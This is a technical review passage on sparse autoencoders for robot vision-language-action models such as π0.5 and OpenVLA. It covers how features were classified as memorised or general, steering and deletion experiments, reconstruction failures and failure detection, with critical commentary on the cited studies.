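The first term is the reconstruction error, which remains even when $\alpha$ is zero. It may be large here because the autoencoder was trained on text. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would show how much of the effect comes from this error. Swann and colleagues avoid the error by adding a feature's direction to the original activation.

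### Training a TopK autoencoder on π0.5

For the LIBERO version of π0.5, Swann and colleagues recorded activations on 1,693 episodes (about 273,000 time steps) from 40 tasks. For the DROID version, they used 2,000 episodes (about 567,000 time steps) with 1,545 different instructions, and deliberately included 250 failures. They averaged the activations over all image and text tokens to get one vector per layer at each time step.

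The autoencoder first normalises each vector $x$:

$$\tilde x = \frac{(x - b) - \mu}{\lVert (x - b) - \mu \rVert}.$$

The learned vector $b$ starts at the geometric median of the training activations, a centre that outliers barely affect. $\mu$ is the average entry of $x - b$. Every normalised vector has length 1, so moments with large activations don't dominate training.

The encoder then computes one number per sparse feature and keeps only the $k$ largest:

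$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde x)).$$

If the encoder computes $(0.5, -0.2, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $k$ is 2, the code is $(0.5, 0, 0.3, 0)$. Choosing $k$ sets the maximum number of active features directly, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had to tune a penalty. The ReLU changes the result only when fewer than $k$ of the numbers are positive.

The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, adds the results and reverses the normalisation. Every direction has length 1. Without this constraint, the network could halve a feature's strength and double the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction, so strengths would not be comparable between features.

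A feature that never reaches the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't improve it. Swann and colleagues count a feature as dead after 500 training steps without activity. They add an auxiliary loss, which makes up to 512 dead features reconstruct whatever the active ones missed:

$$L = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{C} + \frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2}{C}.$$

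Here $e$ is the error that the active features leave in the normalised vector, $\hat e$ is the dead features' reconstruction of that error, and $C$ is the variance of the activations.

| Part of the model | Layers | Width | Dictionary size | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, PaliGemma backbone | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 100 |
| π0.5, action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 64 |
| OpenVLA, Llama 2 backbone | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 100 |

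The sparse autoencoders' dictionaries are unusually small. Researchers normally make them larger than the layer's width because a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions. In π0.5, larger dictionaries mostly added dead features, probably because robot datasets are small. Swann and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, but could not relate its components to tasks or their stages.

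The most active features of a sample episode reappeared when the team retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points. In a sample of 120 features from six layers, the team judged 95 (79%) interpretable, meaning they could match the feature to a recognisable event or visual state. A feature that responds to a single office counts as interpretable, so the figure doesn't show that the features are general. The team also had no baseline of random directions to rule out coincidence.

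### Four measures of generality

Swann and colleagues sort thousands of features automatically, using four statistics computed from when each feature is active. They treat a feature as active from when its strength exceeds 0.1 until it returns to zero, so small fluctuations don't count as new onsets.

In a hypothetical set of ten episodes of 100 steps each, a grasp feature is active in nine episodes, for five steps when the gripper closes and five when it opens. Another feature responds to the wallpaper in one episode and stays active for 90 steps.

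| Measure | Definition | Grasp feature | Single-episode feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode coverage, $c$ | Share of episodes in which the feature is active | 9/10 = 0.9 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Onset count, $\bar o$ | Average number of times it switches on in an active episode | 2 | 1 |
| Relative run length, $\bar\ell$ | Average length of an active stretch, divided by episode length | 5/100 = 0.05 | 90/100 = 0.9 |
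| Peak activation, $\bar a$ | Highest strength in each active episode, averaged | 0.4 (assumed) | 0.6 (assumed) |

The team labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset, 15 general and 15 memorised. They looked at a feature's activity within an episode, then at the episodes where it was strongest, and left out ambiguous cases. A logistic regression on the four measures then estimated the probability that a feature is general. For LIBERO it is

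$$P = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The grasp feature scores $-4.20 + 3.78 + 1.62 + 0.21 - 0.02 = 1.39$, which gives a probability of 0.80. The single-episode feature scores −2.14, or 0.11. The formula for DROID gives more weight to coverage and less to onsets:

$$P = \sigma(-1.78 + 0.74\,\bar o + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,\bar a - 1.04\,\bar\ell).$$

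Swann and colleagues tested each classifier by leaving out one labelled feature at a time and predicting its label from the rest. The predictions were correct for all 30 LIBERO features and 29 of the 30 DROID features. The test contained only clear cases, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how well the classifiers label the thousands of other features. The test is also partly circular, because the team was instructed to consult coverage and onset count when labelling features, and these are the classifiers' inputs.

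### Memorised features under LIBERO and DROID training

The classifiers labelled nearly all features as memorised.

| Model and data | Layers | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | All four PaliGemma layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| π0.5, DROID | All four PaliGemma layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
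| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | All five Llama layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues put more weight on the differences than on the absolute shares, and conclude that larger and more varied training data produces more general features. However, the difference between LIBERO and DROID is hard to interpret because each dataset has its own classifier. For a feature with 40% coverage, an onset count of 1.5, a peak of 0.1 and a relative run length of 0.05, the LIBERO formula gives a probability of 0.35 and the DROID formula 0.56, so the feature would count as memorised in LIBERO but general in DROID. DROID episodes also average 284 steps, against 162 in LIBERO, which leaves more time for repeated onsets. Applying one formula to both datasets would give a fairer comparison.

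The OpenVLA result adds little evidence for the trend. It comes from a different model and only 428 episodes, and the paper's appendix is inconsistent about the fine-tuning data. The appendix lists a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but says the LIBERO-Goal recordings match the model's fine-tuning.

Knowledge insulation is a training method that stops the action expert's errors from changing the backbone, so the backbone keeps more of what it learned from web data. Both public versions of π0.5 in the table were trained with it and still have a high share of memorised features. To measure its effect, Swann and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID with and without it. Without it, the median probability that a layer 5 feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. With it, the median was 0.206.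 Episode coverage also fell during ordinary fine-tuning and rose with knowledge insulation. All these medians are far below 0.5, and the differences are too small to predict whether a model will work in a new kitchen. Swann and colleagues describe the evidence as weak and ask for a more rigorous test.

### Memorised or merely rare

A feature can be active in few episodes because the model memorised those episodes or because the event the feature represents is uncommon. The four measures can't distinguish these cases. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this and give two examples of features they consider general but the classifier labels as memorised.

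Feature 1939 in the LIBERO model is active during the first 20 steps of 73% of episodes, whatever the task, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. Because it switches on only once per episode, the LIBERO classifier gives it a probability of about 0.27 of being general. The classifier rejects almost all features with one onset per episode, so it excludes most events that happen once per task, however general they are. Even a feature that is briefly active in every episode, with a peak of 0.4, gets a probability of only 0.42.

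Feature 1381 in the DROID model responds to lids made of metal, glass, paper and plastic in different scenes. It is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid". Those episodes make up only 6.7% of the dataset, so even a perfect lid detector would have to switch on more than twice per episode to count as general.

Swann and colleagues interpret feature 1381 as a response to grasping a lid, but this interpretation is doubtful. The feature's relative run length is 0.99, so once active it stays on for almost the whole episode, including the time before the gripper touches anything. It is also active in 336 episodes whose instructions don't mention a lid, although some of those tasks involve opening a pot. The feature more likely responds to a scene or instruction that involves pots and lids.

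Recovery from a failed grasp is also rare, but the robot needs this skill in many scenes, so a feature for it can be general despite low coverage. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a π0.5 feature that is active during such recoveries and spans three directions instead of one. The researchers used it to find failed grasps in about 6.5% of DROID episodes. When they fine-tuned the model without training on those moments, the model took several times as long to reopen the gripper after they had closed it too early.

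Even a feature that responds to only one episode may not show that π0.5 memorised that episode. Any network that processes a distinctive office will have distinctive activations there, whether or not it trained on that office. The autoencoder can also memorise episodes itself. It has 2,048 features for 1,693 LIBERO episodes, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and training passes over the frames 100 times, so it could almost dedicate one feature to each episode.

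If either explanation is right, a network that has never seen the robot data should also have many "memorised" features. Swann and colleagues trained an autoencoder on such a network, the original SigLIP image encoder. They found denser activity that did not follow events such as grasps, but they made this comparison only by eye, on one episode. Running the classifier on SigLIP would show how much of the 98% can be explained without memorisation by π0.5. For rare events, it would be better to measure coverage only among the episodes where the event occurs. The lid feature's coverage is then 86%, if the word "lid" identifies those episodes.

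There is separate evidence that VLA models memorise, such as the collapse in their success rate when objects are moved slightly. Without these controls, the share of single-episode features adds little to that evidence.

### The same measures in world-action models

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) reused the four measures to compare VLA models with world-action models, which also learn to predict the future. They added three measures of whether a feature relates to the future: how its direction compares with later activations, how long it stays active, and how well its strength predicts the coming movements. A classifier labelled each feature as memorised, reactive (tied to the present situation) or predictive. The table shows the results for activations that represent the current observation.

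| Policy | Type | Active features | Memorised | Reactive | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | VLA | 1,310 | 67.4% | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 5,108 | 64.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 2,028 | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | World-action | 12,122 | 83.7% | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| LingBot-VA | World-action | 2,170 | 10.3% | 72.7% | 17.0% |
| FastWAM | World-action | 583 | 25.2% | 70.8% | 4.0% |
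| VLA-JEPA | World-action | 3,957 | 76.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% |

LingBot-VA, which predicts the next images before it generates a movement, has the clearest predictive features. They make up 53.2% of the features in its activations for those predicted images. It takes 4.7 seconds to produce a chunk of movements, compared with 0.1 seconds for π0.5.

The share of π0.5's features classified as memorised is 64% here and 97% in the LIBERO results of Swann and colleagues. The two studies used different layers, autoencoders and classifiers, so this share depends heavily on the method. It also does not track performance on LIBERO. Almost all of X-VLA's features are memorised, and it completes 95.8% of the tasks, while π0 has far fewer memorised features and completes 66.9%.

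The low share for LingBot-VA may have a simpler cause. Mai and colleagues could test it only on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long. If the activations come from the same rollouts, a feature tied to one task covers about 10% of that model's episodes, compared with 2.5% for a policy tested on 40 tasks. Dead features distort other comparisons. In VLA-JEPA's activations for movement, 91% of the dictionary is dead, so the 59.8% of features that are predictive is a share of only 92 live features.

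Mai and colleagues separate rare features from memorised ones when they label by hand. They label a feature "rare-reactive" if it follows a phase of the task but appears in too few episodes to count as general. They found 12 of these among 315 features, including three of the 45 from π0.5. The final classifier has no such category. Its 29 training examples for π0.5 equal the combined count of 15 memorised and 14 reactive features, so it apparently wasn't trained on the rare ones. Mai and colleagues call their labels weak annotations and describe the link between predictive features and better behaviour as an association, not a demonstrated cause.

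### Steering with single features

Swann and colleagues tested two of the 32 general features from PaliGemma layer 5 by steering π0.5 in LIBERO. They added a multiple of a feature's direction at every token position, from the tenth time step to the end of the episode. The robot executed five movements of each chunk before the model processed a new image.

| Feature | Normally active | Tasks | Behaviour with steering |
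|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | When the gripper is above the object, before a grasp | Bowl from drawer to plate; moka pot on stove; soup in basket | The arm hovers above the object and doesn't grasp it |
| 1902 | While the arm carries an object, most strongly near the goal | Bowl from drawer to plate; mug on plate; soup in basket | The arm skips the grasp and moves straight to the goal |

In the soup task, steering with feature 1902 made the arm push the basket out of the way. Each feature's effect was consistent across the three tasks and fits what the feature seems to represent. This is good qualitative evidence that single features can change which phase of the task the arm carries out. But the March version reports no steering strength, number of rollouts or random-direction control for these tests, so they don't show how reliable the effect is or how strong the steering must be.

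Both interventions also make the robot fail. Feature 128 keeps it in one phase, and feature 1902 produces the movement that would normally follow a successful grasp. An engineer could use feature 128 to pause a robot above an object, but simpler software can do that too. LIBERO can't show whether feature 1902 sends the arm to the plate in view or to the plate's usual location. Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature can't distinguish these possibilities, because object and location always occur together in training.

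Swann and colleagues do report a steering strength for a separate test of each layer's sensitivity, in which they steered with ten randomly chosen features per layer at $\alpha = 300$, in five episodes each. The gripper moved furthest off course when they changed the first layer of the action expert, and the effect shrank in later layers. PaliGemma layers had less influence than expert layers at the same depth. Changing the output of PaliGemma's last layer had exactly zero effect, because the expert's attention in π0.5 uses the input to each PaliGemma layer, and the last layer's output plays no part in producing movement. Features from that layer therefore can't steer the robot, although they count towards the averages for memorised features.

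The autoencoder measures a feature's strength after normalisation, so $\alpha = 300$ is not directly comparable with a feature's normal strength. If a centred activation has a length of 1,000, a normal strength of 0.1 corresponds to $\alpha = 100$. If the length is 100, the same strength corresponds to $\alpha = 10$, and $\alpha = 300$ would be far outside the normal range.

Features with a clear meaning don't always have a clear effect when used for steering. Swann and colleagues report that many features with consistent activity had weak or unpredictable effects. Memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to replay a training episode. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in vision-language models, where most sparse features were hard to interpret,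 hard to steer with, or both.

The March version includes no physical tests. According to the later version, strengthening general and semantic features on DROID hardware and in LIBERO produced behaviour that matched their meanings, including some that instructions could not produce. Removing the features destroyed performance, which is weaker evidence for their meanings because many kinds of disruption make a robot fail.

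Steering with autoencoders trained on separate tokens can also redirect a robot to a different object. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports 60 closed-loop trials in which the instruction named one object and the researchers changed two or three sparse features at the noun to select another. The robot went for the new object in 88.3% of trials and placed it in the basket in 75.0% (95% confidence interval about 63% to 84%). Success varied by object pair, from 65% for a computer mouse and a towel to 85% for a bowl and a cable. The autoencoder was trained on about 52 million token activations, roughly a hundred times as many vectors as Swann and colleagues used for DROID. Because the intervention changes the noun's own activations, naming the other object in the instruction might have had the same effect.

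## Sparse features tied to events such as grasping and releasing

Swann and colleagues selected sparse features by their activity and then watched recordings to work out what each feature meant. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues instead start by finding events in the arm's movement, such as a grasp or a release, and then rank every sparse feature by how sharply its activity changes at those events. The ranking needs no manual labels and produces a short list of features to test in closed loop. They train their autoencoders for OpenVLA and π0.5 on each token's activations separately instead of averaging them.

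### From the arm's path to a list of events

The events start as keyframes, which are moments when the gripper's path bends. An existing algorithm, Automatic Waypoint Extraction, finds them by picking the fewest points that can be joined in order by straight lines that stay close to the recorded path. If the arm descends to a bowl, lifts it and carries it sideways to a plate, the keyframes fall roughly at the corners between these movements. Rollouts averaged about four or five keyframes in three LIBERO suites and six or seven in the Long suite.

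Jin and colleagues then group similar keyframes within each task. They describe each keyframe by five camera images from around that moment, the gripper's position, whether the gripper is open or closed, and how much of the rollout has passed. Position alone wouldn't distinguish a grasp from a release when both happen in nearly the same place. A group counts as an event if it appears in at least half of the task's rollouts, which left 35 to 61 events per suite. A vision-language model wrote short labels for OpenVLA's events, but the labels don't affect the ranking.

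The method misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged. An object that slips out of the gripper during a straight movement produces no keyframe.

### Pulse and step templates

For each keyframe, Jin and colleagues take a feature's activity from $w = 5$ steps before to five steps after and compare it with three templates. A pulse fits a feature that is briefly active at the event. A step up fits one that switches on and stays on, and a step down fits one that switches off. At $\delta$ steps from the keyframe, the templates are

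$$q_{\text{pulse}}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{|\delta|}{w+1}, \qquad q_{\text{up}}(\delta) = \begin{cases} -1 & \delta < 0 \\ +1 & \delta \ge 0, \end{cases} \qquad q_{\text{down}} = -q_{\text{up}}.$$

They subtract the mean from each template and scale the template to length 1. The score is the dot product of the template and the activity, with negative scores set to zero.

With a shorter window of two steps on each side, a feature with activity (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) scores 1.10 for the step up, 0.36 for the pulse and 0 for the step down. A feature that stays at 1 scores 0 for all three. Only the best-matching template counts in each rollout, and the average over rollouts and events determines the feature's rank.

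Stronger features still score higher. Activity of (0, 0, 10, 10, 10) has the same shape as the example but scores ten times as high. To test whether timing adds anything, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by average activity alone, either near events or throughout the task, and selected others at random. The event ranking shared only 5% of its top features with the activity rankings in OpenVLA, but about half in π0.5.

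### Scaling one feature

To change a feature, Jin and colleagues encode the activation $h$ as a sparse code $z$ and multiply the strength $z_i$ of feature $i$ by $\alpha$. They decode the code before and after this change and add only the difference to the original activation:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The part of $h$ that the autoencoder can't reconstruct stays in place.

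Here the steering strength $\alpha$ is a multiplier. A value of 0 deletes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 strengthen it. If $z_i$ is 4, then $\alpha = 1.5$ adds $2d_i$ and $\alpha = 0$ subtracts $4d_i$. If $z_i$ is 0, $\alpha$ has no effect, so this edit can strengthen a grasp feature during a grasp but can't activate it beforehand. Swann and colleagues instead added a fixed multiple of the direction at every step.

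### Why a good reconstruction can still break a robot

The simpler alternative is to replace the activation with its reconstruction. Jin and colleagues did this, without changing any feature, to test the autoencoders.

| Part of the model | Layer | Variance explained | Success, unmodified | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
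| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 16 | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

At OpenVLA's layer 16, the autoencoder explains 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never completes a task. Explained variance gives most weight to the activations that vary most, which may not be the ones that determine the robot's movement. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1, and only the second affects the arm. An autoencoder that reproduces the first exactly and replaces the second with its average explains 99.99% of the variance but loses all the variation that affects the arm.

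Such errors are serious in OpenVLA because its action bins are narrow, and closed-loop operation makes recovery unlikely. In most failed rollouts, the predicted movements shrank to almost nothing and stayed there. When the arm doesn't move, the camera image stays the same, so the model gets no new input that could end the stall.

Grant and colleagues saw the same collapse in OpenVLA but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which shares its backbone but outputs continuous numbers. With token-by-token reconstruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 80% of tasks on average across its layers, compared with 95% unmodified. They conclude that the form of the output determines whether autoencoders are usable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binning the actions, because the models also generate them differently. OpenVLA generates its seven action tokens one at a time, so an error in one affects the next,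 while OpenVLA-OFT generates a whole chunk at once.

Reconstruction also loses information about the outcome. Jin and colleagues trained probes to predict from OpenVLA's activations whether a rollout would succeed. On LIBERO-Spatial, balanced accuracy was 98% with the original activations and 79% with the sparse codes.

### Averaging over action tokens

Grant and colleagues compared two ways of using an autoencoder to reconstruct action tokens: reconstructing each token separately, or reconstructing their average and writing the result back to every position. They tested both in five models, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters. The table gives average success rates in simulation.

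| Model | Unmodified | Each token separately | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5, the 50 action tokens stand for 50 successive movements. Giving them all the same averaged activation removes the differences between early and late movements. Keeping more features active doesn't solve this. With 32 to 128 active features, the averaged version succeeded in 13 of 480 rollouts and the token-by-token version in 314.

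Grant and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each model's activations differ between positions. SmolVLA's result may have a simpler explanation, because for technical reasons they replaced only the output of its feed-forward layers and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Jin and colleagues found that OpenVLA also performs better when they reconstruct the feed-forward output instead of the residual stream. At layer 31 on LIBERO-Spatial, the success rates were 83% and 67%, respectively.

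A similar doubt applies to π0.5's backbone, where averaging gave 0% success at layers 0 to 12 but 60% to 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues suggest that late backbone activations vary little by position. But changes to late backbone layers reach few layers of the action expert, and changes to the last layer's output reach none, so even a poor reconstruction might have little effect.

How the autoencoder's edit is written back matters as much as the averaging. When Grant and colleagues added the edit to the original activations instead of replacing them, the success rate with averaging rose from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T and from 3% to 100% in X-VLA. Each figure comes from a single test setting, and X-VLA's 3% starting rate is far below its 80% average in the table. They don't report this test for π0.5.

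These recoveries don't show that the averaged autoencoder is accurate, because adding the difference leaves the activation unchanged when no feature changes, however bad the reconstruction. Grant and colleagues also write that adding the difference and replacing the activation give the same result when the autoencoder handles each token separately. This can't be true in general, because adding the difference preserves whatever a token-by-token autoencoder misses, and replacement lowered π0.5's success from 89.9% to 81.3%. Steering by Swann and colleagues, whose autoencoders also used averages, avoids the collapse because it too preserves what the autoencoder misses.

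Another variant trains the autoencoder to give neighbouring time steps similar codes. It lowered success in all five models compared with ordinary token-by-token training. In four of them, the codes of neighbouring steps became almost identical, which probably removed information about the phase of the task.

### Deleting single features

Jin and colleagues deleted the top features in each ranking one at a time (five per suite in OpenVLA and three in π0.5) and ran five rollouts per task for each deleted feature. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

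| Part of the model | Matched to events | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

Only the OpenVLA results clearly support ranking features by how well they match events. Deleting the model's most active features did little harm, so the larger drop from deleting event-matched features isn't simply due to removing more activity. Timing evidently helps find features the model depends on.

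A feature that matches an event doesn't necessarily control it. For 30 events from LIBERO-Long, Jin and colleagues deleted the best-matching feature both in the task that contained the event and in a different task. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. Weakening features in π0.5's action expert similarly lowered success by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and lifting.

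Deleting one feature barely affects π0.5's backbone, but deleting 16 random active features at once at layer 0 cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 98% to 8%. At layer 5, success fell by 9 to 19 points depending on the suite, and at layer 16 the deletions had no clear effect. This fits the architecture, since a change at an earlier layer reaches more layers of the action expert.

The collapse in the action expert is less informative than its size suggests, because deleting features chosen for high activity caused it just as reliably. Deleting a strong feature also changes the activations more than deleting a weak one, so the random features are not a fair control. Jin and colleagues therefore ran another test at layer 17, with changes of the same length in every direction. Scaling the selected feature to 0.6 cut success from 99% to 77%. The best-matching principal component cut it to 79.5%, a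 single raw activation to 83% and a random direction to 89%. The sparse feature had the largest effect, but its lead over the principal component is within the margin of error, and a random direction produced almost half the drop. In OpenVLA, changes of this size had no clear effect in any direction.

Much of the damage from deleting an event-matched feature builds up over the rollout. In tests on 12 tasks, all started from positions where unmodified π0.5 succeeded, deleting one such feature at layer 17 for the whole rollout reduced success to 17%. Deleting it only for the 30 steps before the expected completion reduced success to 71%, compared with 92% for a random feature deleted in the same window.

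Retraining the autoencoder also changes which individual features it finds. On LIBERO-Goal, any two training runs shared at most two of their top five features. Even so, each of the three autoencoders tested for the action expert had features whose deletion cut success by 67 to 89 percentage points on average. The model's sensitivity to such deletions is reproducible, but a feature number identifies a feature only within one autoencoder.

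Grant and colleagues ran a broader version of this test. They named features by comparing each feature's activity in tasks with and without a concept, such as "open" or "bowl", then deleted the features one at a time. Deletion had no effect on success for 92% of concept-task pairs in OpenVLA-OFT, 82% in X-VLA, 59% in GR00T, 54% in π0.5 and 28% in SmolVLA. In most layers of the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of deletions cut success by 50 percentage points or more. In almost every layer of the other three models, under 10% of deletions had an effect that large.

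Grant and colleagues interpret the many null results as a sign that several features share each concept. The features may also be mislabeled. On LIBERO-Object, deleting a π0.5 feature selected for its concept left success at 93%, while deleting one selected because it followed the arm's movements cut success by 14 points. Networks that generate movements thus seem sensitive to features that encode the movement itself, regardless of their labels.

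### Steering strength and the height of a lift

π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long rises as $\alpha$ goes from deletion to no change at every expert layer Jin and colleagues tested. Most of the increase occurs within a narrow range of $\alpha$, so a slight error in its value can make a working policy unstable. Success rates alone can't show whether the arm moves differently when it succeeds.

Jin and colleagues measured how high π0.5 lifted a bowl in two simulated tasks while scaling features in layer 5 of the action expert. They tried three ranked and three random features per task. At $\alpha = 1.5$, feature 948 raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres on a LIBERO-Goal task, and all 30 rollouts succeeded. Feature 846 raised it by 7.2 centimetres on a LIBERO-Spatial task, and all 20 rollouts succeeded.

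These results are notable because value vectors had lowered the arm but not raised it, and because the robot still completed every task. But they don't support the event ranking, because feature 948 was one of the randomly chosen features. The two features also stood out among twelve, so their true effects are probably somewhat smaller than measured.

Follow-up tests with other autoencoders and features found smaller effects. Amplifying feature 21 raised the bowl by only 0.9 centimetres at $\alpha = 1.5$ (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5) and by 0.6 centimetres at $\alpha = 2$. The lift at $\alpha = 1.5$ was 2.2 centimetres higher than with an equally amplified random feature, so the direction matters. A feature chosen for lifting a milk carton did no better than a random one.

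Feature 21 couldn't produce a lift by itself. When Jin and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction, it still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, and amplifying the feature lowered the average lift by 4.1 centimetres. Scaling a feature can adjust a movement the model is already making, but nobody can yet predict which feature and strength will produce a desired change.

### Scaling features on a Mobile ALOHA arm

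The physical test used the same π0.5 policy and Mobile ALOHA arm as the earlier test, where value vectors had failed to redirect the robot between red and yellow chips. This time the instruction named the colour. Jin and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the action expert's activations from real rollouts and measured how close the gripper came to the named chips. They restricted the range of $\alpha$ because badly tuned values could cause large, dangerous movements.

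At layer 17, the more Jin and colleagues suppressed a feature, the farther the gripper stayed from the named chips. The results at earlier layers were noisier. The experiment shows that scaling a sparse feature can alter a real arm's behaviour, but almost any disruption would make the gripper miss its target, and a comparison with unmodified runs doesn't rule out a general disturbance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably control which colour the robot approaches. The lift experiments produced a useful change without failures, but only in simulation.

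### Names that hold on new episodes

Two papers from October 2026 look for sparse features linked to failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on 500 rollouts to find them. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are more strongly associated with clean successes or with one type of failure. Features found this way may separate good rollouts from bad ones without explaining what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by naming the features first.

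The naming procedure starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature can take a concept's name only if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. It must also meet both thresholds on episodes that weren't used to choose the name. These thresholds allow a feature to miss most occurrences of its concept. For example, if there are 1,000 moments when the gripper is about to close, and a feature is active at 93 of them and at 7 other moments, it passes with 93% precision and 9.3% coverage.

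In OpenVLA, the rule found features for both states and actions that kept the same labels in unseen starting positions. Single neurons, raw activations, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA yielded no such features. In π0.5, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per simulated task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw activations.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found so few general features because they averaged over tokens. The OpenVLA counts don't settle whether this is right. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary kept a name in unseen starting positions. That is under 0.4%, about the share that Swann and colleagues classified as general. But the two criteria differ, because a general feature gets no name if its concept isn't on the list. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a few features have reliable names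 and that a strict rule can find them.

### When a feature's name has the wrong sign

Ahmed and colleagues also clamped features at 1.5 times their highest recorded activity. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 directions of movement. The share of steps in the intended direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Where they measured distance, the arm ended 5 to 22 centimetres off its normal course after 20 steps. Clamping other features or adding random directions of equal length never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. The effects in simulation were strong and specific, but a constant push in one direction would normally prevent the robot from finishing its task.

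π0.5 responded in the opposite direction. Clamping a feature named for movement along the positive x axis reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Directions from supervised probes also pointed against the change in activations that would increase the movement. This is a real case of the problem Erramilli described, in which an accurate estimate comes with a direction that moves the true value the wrong way.

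Flow matching may explain this. The action expert predicts how an unfinished chunk should still change, so if the chunk already contains too much movement along x, the correct prediction is negative. A feature that tracks the movement already in the chunk could predict the final action well and still push the output in the opposite direction. This explanation is untested, but the result shows that a feature's name is not enough to choose the sign of an intervention in π0.5.

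Clamping a feature labeled "negative x" raised the share of positive steps to 100%, but it also reduced task success from 100% to 0%. The label was too unreliable to pass the naming rule.

### Detecting and explaining failures

To detect failures, Ahmed and colleagues record whether each named feature is active, how much of the time it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. A linear model turns these numbers $r_j$ into a failure score $s$. The difference from the average score $\bar s$ of a successful frame splits exactly into contributions:

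$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(r_j - \bar r_j).$$

Suppose the concept "bowl grasped" is normally active in 40% of recent frames and has a weight of −2. If it has been active in none of them, it adds $-2 \cdot (0 - 0.4) = 0.8$ to the score. Adding up each concept's contributions shows which concepts triggered the alarm, and a language model turns this list into a short note.

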